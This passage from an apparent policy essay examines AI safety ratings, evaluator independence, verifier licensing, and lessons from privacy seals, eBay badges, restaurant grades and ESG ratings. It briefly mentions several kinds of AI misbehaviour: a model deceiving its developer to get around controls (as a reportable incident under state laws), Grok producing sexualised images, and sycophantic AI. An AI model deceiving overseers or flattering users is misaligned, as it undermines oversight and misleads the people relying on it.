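The effect on the ranking is probably small. The institute averages six domains equally, so if every reviewer lowered a company's grade in one domain by a full letter for not endorsing the statement, its overall score would fall by 0.17. That is less than the gaps in July, when Anthropic led OpenAI by 0.38 and OpenAI led Google by 0.27. If no company endorsed the statement, the indicator would lower every company's grade and leave the order unchanged.

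Companies' answers to the institute's survey can be informative. In responses that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published, OpenAI named several outside bodies that had tested its o3 model and said these testers had received early versions as well as the final one. But one indicator gives companies credit just for answering, which may look like a reward for cooperating with a critic. A developer can lose credit for not replying even if its practices are already public. The institute could drop this indicator and give companies credit only for what their answers reveal.

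Advocacy is more likely to distort how high the grades are overall than how the companies rank. People who believe that nobody should build superintelligence yet will probably be reluctant to give an A to a company that is trying to. That standard is defensible, but a buyer who needs a tool for drafting contracts may not share it. The panel's values therefore affect the finding that no company scored above a C+ more than they affect the finding that Anthropic scored higher than xAI, which raters using other methods also reached.

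Agreement with those other raters cannot rule out a shared bias. Many people who evaluate AI for severe risks chose the work because they were worried about AI. Gyges accuses METR of being too close to Anthropic. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of those companies' staff. He adds that the rules for accountants would generally treat auditors as having a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

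Other critics trace such ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has supplied much of the money and many of the people for work on AI risk. This shared outlook could lead an evaluator to overestimate the danger of AI in general and to trust a company too readily because its staff have the same fears. Misplaced trust is the more serious problem for a buyer choosing between developers.

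METR's published reviews are some evidence of its independence. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and again in October, which an evaluator trying to please the company probably wouldn't have done. But a company can welcome harsh findings. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has been calling on the industry to slow down because AI is speeding up AI research, and a report that Anthropic's research is accelerating supports his argument. Criticism of Anthropic's monitoring is better evidence of independence, because the company has nothing obvious to gain from it.

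Cotra (2026), who works with METR on such investigations, offers a more general reply in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outside scientists would still have to trust that the evaluators were not lying, but they could judge the reasoning themselves, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring an overly friendly evaluator. She also thinks that developers' safety claims are mostly too vague for anyone to verify, so producing evidence should come before auditing.

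This is a better safeguard than looking for evaluators with no personal ties or opinions, because few people understand the most advanced models without having worked with the people who build them. But it depends on the right to publish. When Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in November, readers had to go back to trusting METR's judgment where its ties to the company mattered most.

### Licensing and supervising the raters

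Government could set minimum standards for evaluators and punish those that break them. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an accreditation programme and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The paper also recommends standard terms of engagement, to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and the industry.

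Connecticut has a pilot for independent verification organisations, private bodies that check AI companies, and the FRONTIER Act would license similar bodies nationally. People have also discussed a standards body like FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under federal supervision. It could make every verifier use the same tests, which would give developers less reason to shop around for a lenient one. But the brokerage industry funds FINRA, and a few very large AI developers might have more influence over a similar body than thousands of brokers have over FINRA.

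Licensing a verifier does not make its weak tests valid. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), a survey of American bills and industry proposals, warns that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want are still notoriously difficult to design, and that there is little agreement about the key risks. A supervisor can check whether a verifier owns shares in a client or ran the tests it reported, but would struggle to check whether those tests could have caught a rare and severe danger.

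The European Union already regulates ESG raters. Since July 2026, they have needed authorisation or another form of approval to operate there. They must disclose their methods and manage conflicts of interest, and they face limits on combining ratings with businesses such as consulting. The rules do not prescribe how to score a company, so raters can still reach different views.

Similar rules would help address conflicts of interest arising from AI evaluators' funding and aims. The Future of Life Institute would have to explain how its campaign relates to its grades, and a firm like Goodfire might have to choose between advising a developer and rating it. The rules would help less with access and publication, because ESG raters can do much of their work from outside a company, whereas an embedded evaluator needs its host's cooperation every day.

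ESG raters also differ from licensed verifiers in who chooses them. Investors usually pay for ESG ratings, and a company cannot escape a bad rating by hiring another rater. A developer that must hire a verifier but is free to choose which one can look for the most lenient.

Suppose a government licenses five verifiers. Their false-pass rates are 5%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%.

| How an unsafe developer gets its verifier | Chance of passing | Chance if the licence requires a rate of 10% or less |
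|---|---|---|
| The government assigns one at random | 11% | 7% |
| It picks the most lenient | 20% | 10% |
| It tries each until one passes it | 45% | 19% |

The last row assumes that the verifiers make independent errors. With all five licensed, letting developers choose their verifier almost doubles the chance that an unsafe developer passes, and letting them try again more than doubles it again. A stricter licence helps in every case, but the government would first have to measure the false-pass rates, and there are too few known cases to do this for severe risks. The government could more easily assign the verifiers and require them to report every engagement to the supervisor, including those that a developer broke off.

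Assigning evaluators to developers requires enough evaluators to choose from. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its team at Anthropic has six people. Banning staff from moving between evaluators and developers would shrink the pool further, at least for a few years. Strict licensing could also shrink it, as it did in India, where several global ESG raters left, and there are fewer AI safety evaluators than ESG raters.

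A government should also be wary of requiring licences for raters that no developer hires. The Future of Life Institute's grades have no legal force, so readers can ignore them. If the institute needed a licence to publish them, officials who disliked its campaigns could refuse one. Licensing makes more sense for verifiers whose approval a law requires or rewards.

Anthropic plans to propose by December 15, 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Buyers can judge the proposal partly by whether it would let Anthropic dismiss an evaluator and who would settle disputes over redactions. Under the current terms, Anthropic decides which material is confidential enough to redact.

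## Which developers seek a label, and how unsafe ones can imitate safe ones

A label can mislead even when the rater is honest and the test is sound, if mostly less safe developers apply for it. Applying is voluntary, and a company with a poor safety record may have the most to gain from a reassuring label. Website privacy seals had this problem in the 2000s.

### Privacy seals on untrustworthy websites

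TRUSTe charged websites up to $7,999 a year to certify their privacy practices, and its members displayed the seal on their sign-up and checkout pages. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) compared certified and uncertified sites among about half a million of the most popular websites.

Edelman judged which sites were trustworthy using data from SiteAdvisor, whose software visited sites automatically. The software gave a different email address to every sign-up form it found and counted the messages that followed. It installed each program a site offered on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. It also looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to other bad sites. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

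He also examined a rival seal, BBBOnLine, from the Better Business Bureau.

| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified by TRUSTe | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Not certified by TRUSTe | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| Certified by BBBOnLine | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

One in 591 trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with one in 264 untrustworthy ones. A seal should raise a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it, so this one should have lowered trust. The drop should have been small in absolute terms, because about 95% of sites with the seal were trustworthy.

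Certified sites still did worse when Edelman compared only sites with forms or downloads, and when he accounted for a site's popularity and type. He made the first comparison because a shop with sign-up forms has more ways to fail an automated test than a page of text, which might have explained why certified sites failed more often.

TRUSTe answered an earlier version of the criticism on Edelman's blog. It said that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes wrongly called sites untrustworthy. It added that two of the four sites Edelman had named were no longer members and that it had listed a third by mistake.

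TRUSTe was right that the two organisations measured different things, since its rules did not limit how many emails a site sent or what software it offered. But visitors presumably cared about both. A test that was too harsh on all sites would not explain why certified sites failed more often. Mistakes in the membership list would close the gap between certified and uncertified sites only if they accounted for 28 of the 50 bad sites.

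TRUSTe's membership also seems to have worsened. None of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. These figures cover more members than the table, which includes only popular sites. Edelman had no records of sites' earlier behaviour, so he judged past members by how they behaved later. The early figures could therefore miss bad sites that closed or reformed before SiteAdvisor tested them.

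### Why a lax standard attracts the wrong applicants

At first TRUSTe required only that a site have a privacy policy, and it later relied mainly on sites' self-assessments. It revoked two certificates in ten years. Users had sent it 3,416 complaints since January 2003, and it did not require any member to change anything in response.

When nearly everyone can pass, only those who gain more from the label than it costs will apply. In an invented example, a shop that customers already trust gains 2 from a seal, while an unknown site that installs spyware gains 10. If the seal costs 5 and both are sure to pass, only the spyware site applies. An AI developer with a good reputation may likewise gain little from a label, while one that has just had a serious incident may need it to keep its corporate customers.

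This makes separation harder than it was in the earlier examples, where safe and unsafe developers earned the same premium. A fee can attract the safe developer and deter the unsafe one only if

safe pass rate / unsafe pass rate > unsafe developer's gain / safe developer's gain

If the unsafe developer has five times as much to gain, the safe one must be more than five times as likely to pass. With a pass rate of 90% for safe developers, the false-pass rate must be below 18%. A rate of 20% was low enough in the earlier example with a premium of 10, but here any fee high enough to deter the unsafe developer would also deter the safe one.

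Visitors should eventually learn to ignore a seal like TRUSTe's, and sites should then stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that visitors learned slowly. TRUSTe's founding members were respectable companies, and they gave the seal a good reputation, which made it valuable to the less respectable ones that joined later. Hundreds of sites renewed every year, which suggests that the seal paid for itself. A site could easily check by showing the seal to a random half of its visitors and comparing how many in each half registered.

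The same could happen to a new AI label. A rater will want well-known, careful developers as its first customers, and their participation will make the label more valuable to a careless developer that applies later. Buyers should therefore look at recent recipients as well as the famous early ones.

BBBOnLine was stricter. It evaluated applicants in detail and required them to belong to a local branch of the Better Business Bureau, which had its own conditions. Its members included clearly fewer bad sites than TRUSTe's. The evidence that they were better than uncertified sites is weaker, because a group of 287 ordinary sites would include about seven bad ones on average, and three or fewer about 7% of the time.

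BBBOnLine's stricter checks also took time. It had a backlog of applicants and had issued only 631 certificates, and it later closed the programme to new applicants. A strict rater would have less trouble keeping up with the most advanced AI developers, because there are so few of them. It could struggle if it also tried to certify the thousands of companies that build products on their models.

### When eBay raised the bar

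In 2009, the online marketplace eBay replaced its "Powerseller" badge with a "Top Rated Seller" badge, which also required sellers to have very few low ratings and very few disputes with buyers. The share of sellers with a badge fell from about 10% to 4%.

*Raising the Bar* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019) used eBay's internal records to study the change in about 400 product categories. Ordinary feedback scores were little help because they averaged 99.3% positive. The researchers instead divided each seller's positive ratings by all of its sales, so a buyer who left no rating counted against the seller.

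The new rules applied everywhere, but some categories lost a much larger share of their badges than others, and the average quality of new sellers rose more in those categories. For every extra 10% of badged sellers who lost the badge, quality rose by about 0.6 percentage points over the first three months, and an effect of about 0.4 points remained later in the year.

Most of the improvement seems to have come from better sellers entering the market. In the first six months, the only existing sellers who clearly improved were those who lost their badge and regained it within three months. This pattern is the opposite of TRUSTe's, and it suggests that a demanding standard can attract better sellers as well as identify them.

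The stricter badge may also have helped the worst sellers. When many decent sellers have no badge, buyers think less badly of those without one. The American Economic Association's *Market design and third-party certificates* (2023) quotes Hui as saying that more sellers of both very low and very high quality entered. In the 2019 working paper, the increase in quality at the top was statistically clear, but the fall at the bottom was not. If a stricter AI label left several respectable developers without one, an unsafe developer could likewise pass as one of them more easily.

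eBay had advantages that an AI safety rater lacks. It had a record of every sale and every complaint, so it could judge sellers by what happened to their customers. It also gave badged sellers a 20% discount on its commission and a higher place in search results, so good sellers had reasons to want the badge even if buyers ignored it.

### Which AI companies answer the raters

Nobody has yet run the same independent tests on certified and uncertified AI products, as Edelman did for privacy seals. A 35-question survey that the Future of Life Institute sent to all nine companies in its July 2026 index gives some evidence on which companies cooperate with raters. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

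| Companies | Average overall score | Average grade for current harms |
|---|---|---|
| The five that answered | 1.83 | 1.82 |
| The four that did not | 0.58 | 0.60 |

Every company that answered got a higher overall score than every company that did not, although Z.ai beat Alibaba Cloud by only 0.01. If answering had nothing to do with scores, a complete split like this would happen once in 126 times.

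Part of the gap comes from the method, because the institute gives credit for answering and the answers can supply facts that reviewers would otherwise find missing. That should matter less for the current harms grade, which relies mainly on benchmark results, reported incidents and product safeguards. The gap is just as wide there, so the reward for answering probably does not explain most of it. Alibaba Cloud and Meta are exceptions to the pattern. Alibaba Cloud did not answer and got a C− for current harms, while Meta answered and got a D−.

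The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index shows a similar pattern. Wan and colleagues asked companies to report on their own practices, and seven of the 13 did. The three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) averaged 78, and all of them wrote reports. The three lowest (Mistral, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 15, and none of them did. The other seven companies averaged 36, and four of them wrote reports. If those four scored about the same as the three in that group that didn't, companies that wrote reports averaged about 54 and the rest about 26.

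In both cases the better-rated companies came forward, unlike at TRUSTe. This is probably because answering a survey does not earn a company a seal, and an unflattering answer can lower its grade. OpenAI, for example, told the institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of a serious incident. Companies with good news therefore have more reason to reply.

Even so, these figures cannot show whether silent companies are hiding anything dangerous. For the transparency index, the link is nearly circular, because the index measures disclosure and a company that writes a report about its practices has disclosed more. The current harms grade is better evidence, but it covers only harms that outsiders already know about, so it leaves out anything a silent company has kept secret.

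Companies have other reasons not to reply. Some have fewer staff to spare, or lawyers who worry about how a court would read the answers. Others object to the rater. Mistral releases its models' weights, so customers can add their own safety controls, and it complained that the institute's approach penalises this, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the growing number of replies "shows that they care", though the companies might care only about the grade.

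A company may also cooperate with one rater and not another. Anthropic answered the institute's survey but did not write a report for the transparency index. It still scored higher on the index than OpenAI, which did write one. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI neither answered the survey nor wrote a report. Refusing to deal with several unrelated raters is stronger evidence about a company than leaving one email unanswered, but outsiders still can't tell from it what the company knows.

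A change in one company's behaviour is just as hard to interpret. xAI answered earlier surveys but not the 2026 one, and its score fell from 1.17 to 0.65. The missing answers may have lowered its score, or xAI may have declined to answer because it had less good to report. Reviewers also criticised xAI over reports that its Grok model had generated sexualised images of people, including minors, which would have lowered its score even if it had answered the survey.

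Outside tests can partly make up for a company's silence because they do not need its help. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model from Mistral or DeepSeek, so these companies' silence leaves less unknown about how their models behave. Silence matters more for questions that only the company can answer, such as how well it protects unreleased models or how it responds when an employee raises a concern.

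### Improving only what is scored

A developer that wants a label can become safer or just get better at passing. eBay's sellers aimed for the pass mark. In *Designing Quality Certificates*, Hui, Jin and Liu studied a 2016 redesign of eBay's Top Rated badge, which made it depend less on buyers' ratings and more on eBay's own data, such as whether parcels arrived on time. Sellers, especially those near the pass mark, improved on the measures that counted, and many settled just above the mark, as Sifat and Alam (2026) report in *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do*.

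That was an improvement for buyers who cared about delivery times. The new badge influenced buyers more in categories where eBay's data matched their own experience, and less where it did not. The researchers also advise platforms to watch for declining quality in anything the badge does not measure. Sellers' profile pages already showed more detailed ratings, but fewer than 1% of buyers looked at them, so sellers had little reason to worry about anything that did not affect the badge.

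Shifting effort this way can raise a developer's score while making the developer less safe. Suppose a developer moves three engineers from monitoring how its staff use unreleased models, which no rater scores, to blocking the harmful requests in a well-known test. If each engineer prevented two incidents a year in the old job and prevents one in the new job, the score rises but three more incidents happen each year.

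Choosing easier cases also raises a score. A hospital graded on how many heart patients survive surgery can improve its grade by treating them better or by turning away the sickest. If it operates on 90 ordinary patients, of whom 2% die, and 10 very ill ones, of whom 20% die, its death rate is 3.8%. Refusing the ten very ill patients cuts the rate to 2% without improving its surgery. A rater can adjust for how ill the patients are, but then the hospital gains by recording them as sicker than they are. An AI developer could similarly submit its safest product for certification and leave riskier ones out of the certificate's scope.

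A developer can truthfully say that outsiders tested a model before its release even if its own staff had already been using it widely for weeks, and a rater that asks only whether testing came before release will miss that internal use. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". It was the only company to explain the timing of outside testing relative to internal use, so it looks worse here partly because it was candid.

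Some signs of safety are easy for any developer to copy. Only two of the nine companies, Anthropic and xAI, publish the standing instructions they give their chatbots. xAI started publishing its instructions after unauthorised changes to them twice made Grok misbehave. Publishing them is useful, but a company with a failing grade can do it as easily as the company with the highest grade, so it does little to distinguish them.

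Written policies are nearly as easy to copy, especially when the scoring criteria are public. Stelling and colleagues found that companies outside the five leading developers had the highest score on 24 of their 65 criteria. They suggest that the leaders could learn from these companies, but also that a company can more easily publish ambitious promises when it is under less pressure to carry them out. They disclose that SaferAI contributed to the framework of one such company, G42, which then came third of 12 in their ranking. The advice may have made G42 safer, or it may have only taught G42 what the rater wanted to see, and readers cannot tell which from the score.

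### Promises that developers can withdraw

A company gives up almost nothing when it pledges to stop work on a model that becomes too dangerous. It has to make a sacrifice only if a model approaches the danger threshold, and until then it benefits from looking careful. An unsafe developer can therefore make the same pledge as a safe one and drop it when a model gets close to the threshold.

Four companies retreated from such pledges. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause unilaterally with one to consider pausing, depending partly on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its safeguards in light of the risks from other companies' models, provided that it acknowledges the change publicly, the overall risk of severe harm does not rise, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other companies'. The institute's reviewers judged that Google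 DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in its earlier frameworks, and that Meta had also weakened its own.

Rules that let a developer set its safeguards relative to its competitors' can lower everyone's standards even if nobody breaks them. Suppose three developers have safeguards scoring 10, 8 and 5 on some scale, and each may weaken its own as long as it stays ahead of the developer below it.

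1. The second developer drops from 8 to 6, which is still better than 5.
2. The first can then drop from 10 to 7, which is still better than 6.
3. Both remain ahead of the developer below them, but the best safeguards available have fallen from 10 to 7.

OpenAI's condition on overall risk should prevent this in its own case, provided that somebody can check whether the risk has risen.

A careful developer might drop a pledge to pause for good reasons. If its competitors would continue anyway, pausing alone could let a less careful company take the lead without making anybody safer. A withdrawn pledge is therefore weak evidence that a company is unsafe, but a buyer who chose the company because of the pledge has still lost the reason for that choice. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had sometimes weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Without a log of changes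 and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company revised a commitment for good reasons or became less committed to safety.

A company's rating can rise even after it weakens a safety commitment. The institute's reviewers gave Anthropic's framework a C+ in December 2025 and a B− in July 2026, although Anthropic had weakened its pause commitment in between. They liked the new policy's detailed thresholds and risk tiers, and the panel had also gained a member. One reviewer still thought that weakening the commitment had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Evidently, adding detail can raise a company's rating more than dropping its most demanding promise lowers it.

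Raters could make promises harder to withdraw by keeping a record of every version of them and deducting points when a developer removes a commitment without an equivalent replacement. A developer that meant to keep its pledge could also write it into customers' contracts and offer a refund if it went back on it. The refund term would be expensive for a developer that expected to break the pledge, but not for a sincere one.

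Signing a promise that someone else wrote takes even less effort than writing one. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues count twelve that did so and six that had not, including Mistral and Z.ai. Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, is the only leader among the nine indexed companies to have signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, yet the reviewers gave Z.ai an F for existential safety. They evidently gave the signature little weight, but a buyer who saw only a list of signatories might be impressed by it.

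### What compulsory assessment would change

Developers can't hide by staying silent if they all have to take part. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 already require the largest developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer assesses whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews its assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company.

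SB 53 and the RAISE Act also require developers to report critical safety incidents. One such incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York, but only 24 hours in either state if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

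The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's binding AI Act. Signatories agree to base decisions about developing and releasing models on whether the risks are acceptable, to protect models from theft, and to describe how each model should behave. They must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and send updates every four weeks until they have resolved the problem.

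Companies can choose whether to sign the code, so it does not end self-selection. Mistral, which came last in the index, signed the whole code, while Meta, which came fourth, refused. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A buyer who treated a signature as evidence of safety would have preferred Mistral to Meta, the opposite of the institute's ranking.

Under the duties described above, the developer itself writes the framework, sets the thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. The proposed FRONTIER Act would add licensed outside verifiers. Outside verification matters because a duty to follow one's own framework resembles TRUSTe's original rule, which required a privacy policy but not a good one. One TRUSTe member's policy allowed it to share users' email addresses, and a test address given to the site received 485 messages in a week. The state laws are stricter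 because they specify what a framework must cover, but a developer can still choose lenient thresholds.

Compulsory assessment would correct the selection that Edelman found by improving the pool of applicants, but it would not strengthen a weak test. If every site had needed a TRUSTe seal, certified sites would have been no better or worse than average, so visitors would have learned nothing from the seal.

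A mandate can make a label less reliable. In the earlier example with a premium of 10, only safe developers applied, so every labelled developer was safe despite the test's errors. If the law makes every developer take that test, the cost of applying no longer keeps unsafe developers away, and only 66% of labelled developers are safe, the same as when a higher premium attracted the unsafe ones. Buyers do learn more about developers without a label, because these have now failed the test, whereas under a voluntary scheme they might never have heard of it. To give buyers this information without making the label less reliable, a government would need a more accurate test than a voluntary label does, or would have to publish detailed results instead of only who passed.

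Developers would still have reason to game a compulsory assessment. The factory audits in Gujarat were compulsory, but many auditors reported false readings under the old system. A company has more reason to prepare for a specific test when it must pass to sell its product than when the test only earns it a voluntary label. Developers will also learn what the test contains if it stays the same from year to year.

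A mandate gives the assessor powers that a voluntary rater lacks. The assessor could test models without notice, including while only the developer's own staff are using them. It could choose which of a company's products to examine, so the company could not submit only its safest one. It could also change some of the questions each time and occasionally inspect an area that does not count towards the score, to see whether the developer has neglected it.

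## Whether buyers, investors and insurers reward safety

Even an accurate and honest label rewards safety only if its readers act on it. A clearer design can help any who fail to act because they misunderstand the label, but it can't help with any who understand it and have nothing to gain by choosing the safer developer.

### What people do with accurate information

Erlei and colleagues set up a simulated AI market in which 330 participants each made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was genuine or a patch of skin looked cancerous. For each decision, they could decide themselves or pick one of ten AI systems to decide for them. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own.

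The experiment used a 3 by 2 design, varying whether three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad and whether participants saw an accuracy score for each system. A third of the bad systems also had high accuracy scores. An additional group faced nine bad systems but saw a second score, for data quality, which revealed all nine.

| Bad systems out of ten | Chance that a system with a high accuracy score is good | Chance that such a system answers correctly | Extra correct answers per ten decisions when participants saw accuracy scores |
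|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 67% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 25% | 34% | 0.3 (could be chance) |

In the study in the last row, even the systems with high scores did worse than an unaided person. A participant who interpreted the scores correctly would have ignored all the systems, but many participants used them.

The accuracy scores changed which AI systems people chose, but not how often they used AI. That still helps good developers take business from bad ones. But participants who could identify the good system with certainty used it for only about 58% of their decisions. As a result, they could expect about five fewer correct answers than the 27 they would have expected from always using it. Erlei and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI.

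These labels covered accuracy, which directly affected participants' earnings. Erlei and colleagues leave safety to future work and warn that users might underestimate risks even with full disclosure. Prices were also fixed, so the experiment could not show whether good systems could have commanded higher prices.

### Trust labels and willingness to pay

Experiments on labels that call an AI system trustworthy have had mixed results. The most favourable come from *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026), which reports three experiments with fictional AI systems. In the largest, 846 people, nearly all in the UK, rated two systems each. Their intention to use a system averaged 4.0 on a seven-point scale when it had a label and 3.4 when it did not. Those who had seen a label on one system also rated the unlabelled one lower, at 3.0 compared with 3.3.

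The unravelling argument depends on this suspicion of unlabelled products. But the researchers told participants when a system had no certificate, and sellers of real products do not advertise that. The participants also had no way to check whether the label was any good. The experiments therefore show that a label can persuade people, but a lax label might persuade them just as well. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites research in which seals on shopping websites raised users' trust, yet Edelman found that sites with the TRUSTe seal were worse than those without it.

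*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not affect trust in an AI system, except among people who trusted the organisation that issued them. Few people would trust a new rater at first. *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024) found that calling AI in cars "trustworthy" did not significantly affect whether people felt positive about it or believed it would serve their interests. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) relays one possible explanation for the mixed results, which is that labels work best for moderately trustworthy systems and do little for those at either extreme.

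Researchers also disagree about whether labels matter more when the stakes are higher. Scharowski and colleagues (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, found that they did. De Almeida and colleagues found no clear difference in how much labels mattered for a system that screens job applicants and one that recommends music. If people treat a label as general reassurance, they may not ask which risks it covers.

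A warning label can make people trust a product less without making it much less influential. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people used an AI system that tended to tell them what they wanted to hear. Explicit warnings about this tendency slightly reduced people's trust in the system and how likely they said they were to use it again. The warnings had little effect on how far its advice swayed them, and people felt just as understood and cared for as without a warning. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that such flattery improves satisfaction scores while making a system less reliable. A developer that removes it may therefore lose customers.

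No one in these experiments had to spend their own money. Choice experiments come closer, because people in them weigh a feature against a price. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), each respondent made six choices between hypothetical subscriptions. The researchers estimated how much each feature and each extra dollar changed the chance of choosing a plan, then divided the first effect by the second. Respondents would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their data out of training. The figures leave out people who wanted neither plan.

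Researchers could use the same method to measure how much buyers would pay for a safety grade, but there seems to be no published estimate. *New Research From Usercentrics* (Laleva, 2026) reports a survey of 11,000 consumers by Usercentrics, which sells privacy software. More than half said they would pay 7% more for brands that are open about how they use data with AI. Respondents did not have to spend any money to say this, and the company benefits from the answer. Both results also concern privacy, which protects the person who pays for it, so they provide little evidence about whether people would pay to protect strangers.

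### What restaurant grades changed

Some of the best-known evidence on what happens when real customers see a safety grade comes from restaurants in Los Angeles County. In November 1997, a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later, the county began issuing grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but customers had not seen the results at the door.

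Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied 13,544 of the restaurants. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B, or roughly $20,000 a year in sales for an average restaurant in the county. Inspection scores also rose by about 5%.

Restaurants might have become cleaner, or inspectors might have become more generous once a bad score could drive customers away. To find out which, Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions for foodborne illness and found that the cards had reduced them by 20%. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited Jin and Leslie's finding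 in 61% of the debates it identified.

Ho and colleagues then showed that the finding does not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck Southern California before grading began, and admissions were already falling from that peak. When the researchers applied the original method to other Southern California counties, they found the same apparent effect, even though those counties had not changed their grading.

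Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply under the same title. They found a pronounced fall in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but no significant fall compared with the rest of Southern California, which is the fairer comparison because it had the outbreak too.

Ho and colleagues neither re-examined nor disputed the revenue and inspection results. So there is still evidence that customers rewarded good grades, but not that the food became safer. An AI label could likewise increase a developer's sales without reducing the harm its models cause, especially if assessors become more lenient as the label becomes more valuable.

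Restaurants are also an easy case because diners see the card just before they choose, they are the ones who will get sick, and another restaurant is usually nearby. Even then, presentation matters. According to *Digitizing Disclosure*, posting San Francisco's hygiene scores on Yelp reduced purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others, and a prominent alert on the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%. An AI safety grade in a long report that few customers open will probably have less effect than one beside the price.

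Leslie doubted that the results would carry over to every market. In a Stanford GSB article (2005), he cited American health plans. Some customers want the cheapest plan and others want the best care, so a single grade would not mean the same thing to everyone. The plans might also work towards the grading criteria instead of their patients' needs. AI models resemble health plans more than kitchens in both respects.

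### What investors did with ESG ratings

The financial benefit of a good ESG rating is less clear than that of a clean restaurant kitchen. Kumar and colleagues describe the research on share returns, profitability and the cost of capital as mixed and inconclusive. They also cite evidence that companies with higher scores rely less on loans and more on securities such as bonds, particularly if they have large institutional shareholders. A good score may make it easier to sell bonds, but companies that investors already trust may also find it easier to get good scores.

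A company can benefit financially from a high rating even if it hasn't earned it. When credit rating agencies took over ESG raters, the agencies' existing clients got higher ESG ratings and borrowed more cheaply, even though the ratings appear to have become worse at predicting bad news. A lower borrowing cost is therefore evidence that investors use a rating, but not that they reward good conduct.

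Kumar and colleagues point out that credit ratings can determine which investments a fund may hold or how much capital a bank must set aside, but ESG ratings do not. Investors can therefore ignore ESG ratings. AI safety ratings have the same weakness, so their effect depends on whether readers choose to use them or someone writes them into a rule.

### Business customers

eWeek advises companies that buy AI to ask suppliers for current test results, independent testing where available, plans for handling incidents, and explanations of any important changes to their safety commitments. Buyers should then judge whether the safeguards suit the work they have in mind. A company that follows this advice uses a poor grade as a reason to ask questions, and may still buy from the developer if it likes the answers.

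There seems to be no published evidence that a safety rating or certificate has increased an AI developer's sales or prices. Higher sales among highly rated developers would not be enough evidence, because these developers also tend to have some of the most capable models. A better test would compare similar contracts before and after a developer gained a certificate, or ask purchasing staff to choose between offers that differ only in price and safety grade.

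Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite industry surveys by Bain and IBM as showing that companies that invest in responsible AI can adopt AI faster. Faster adoption would be a reward for safety, but it would come from better internal management, which doesn't require an outside label. Well-run companies may also be better at both responsible AI and fast adoption.

Large customers can create demand for a certificate by refusing to buy without one, as they did with SOC 2. But customers that check only whether a developer has the certificate give it no reason to exceed the standard.

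### Investors and shareholders

Venture investors say they value responsible AI. Most of the 56 practitioners in the 2026 survey thought it helps companies succeed financially by preventing costly incidents and earning customers' trust. Few felt able to assess the risks themselves, so an outside rating could help them. However, the survey recorded their opinions but not what they paid for stakes in safer companies.

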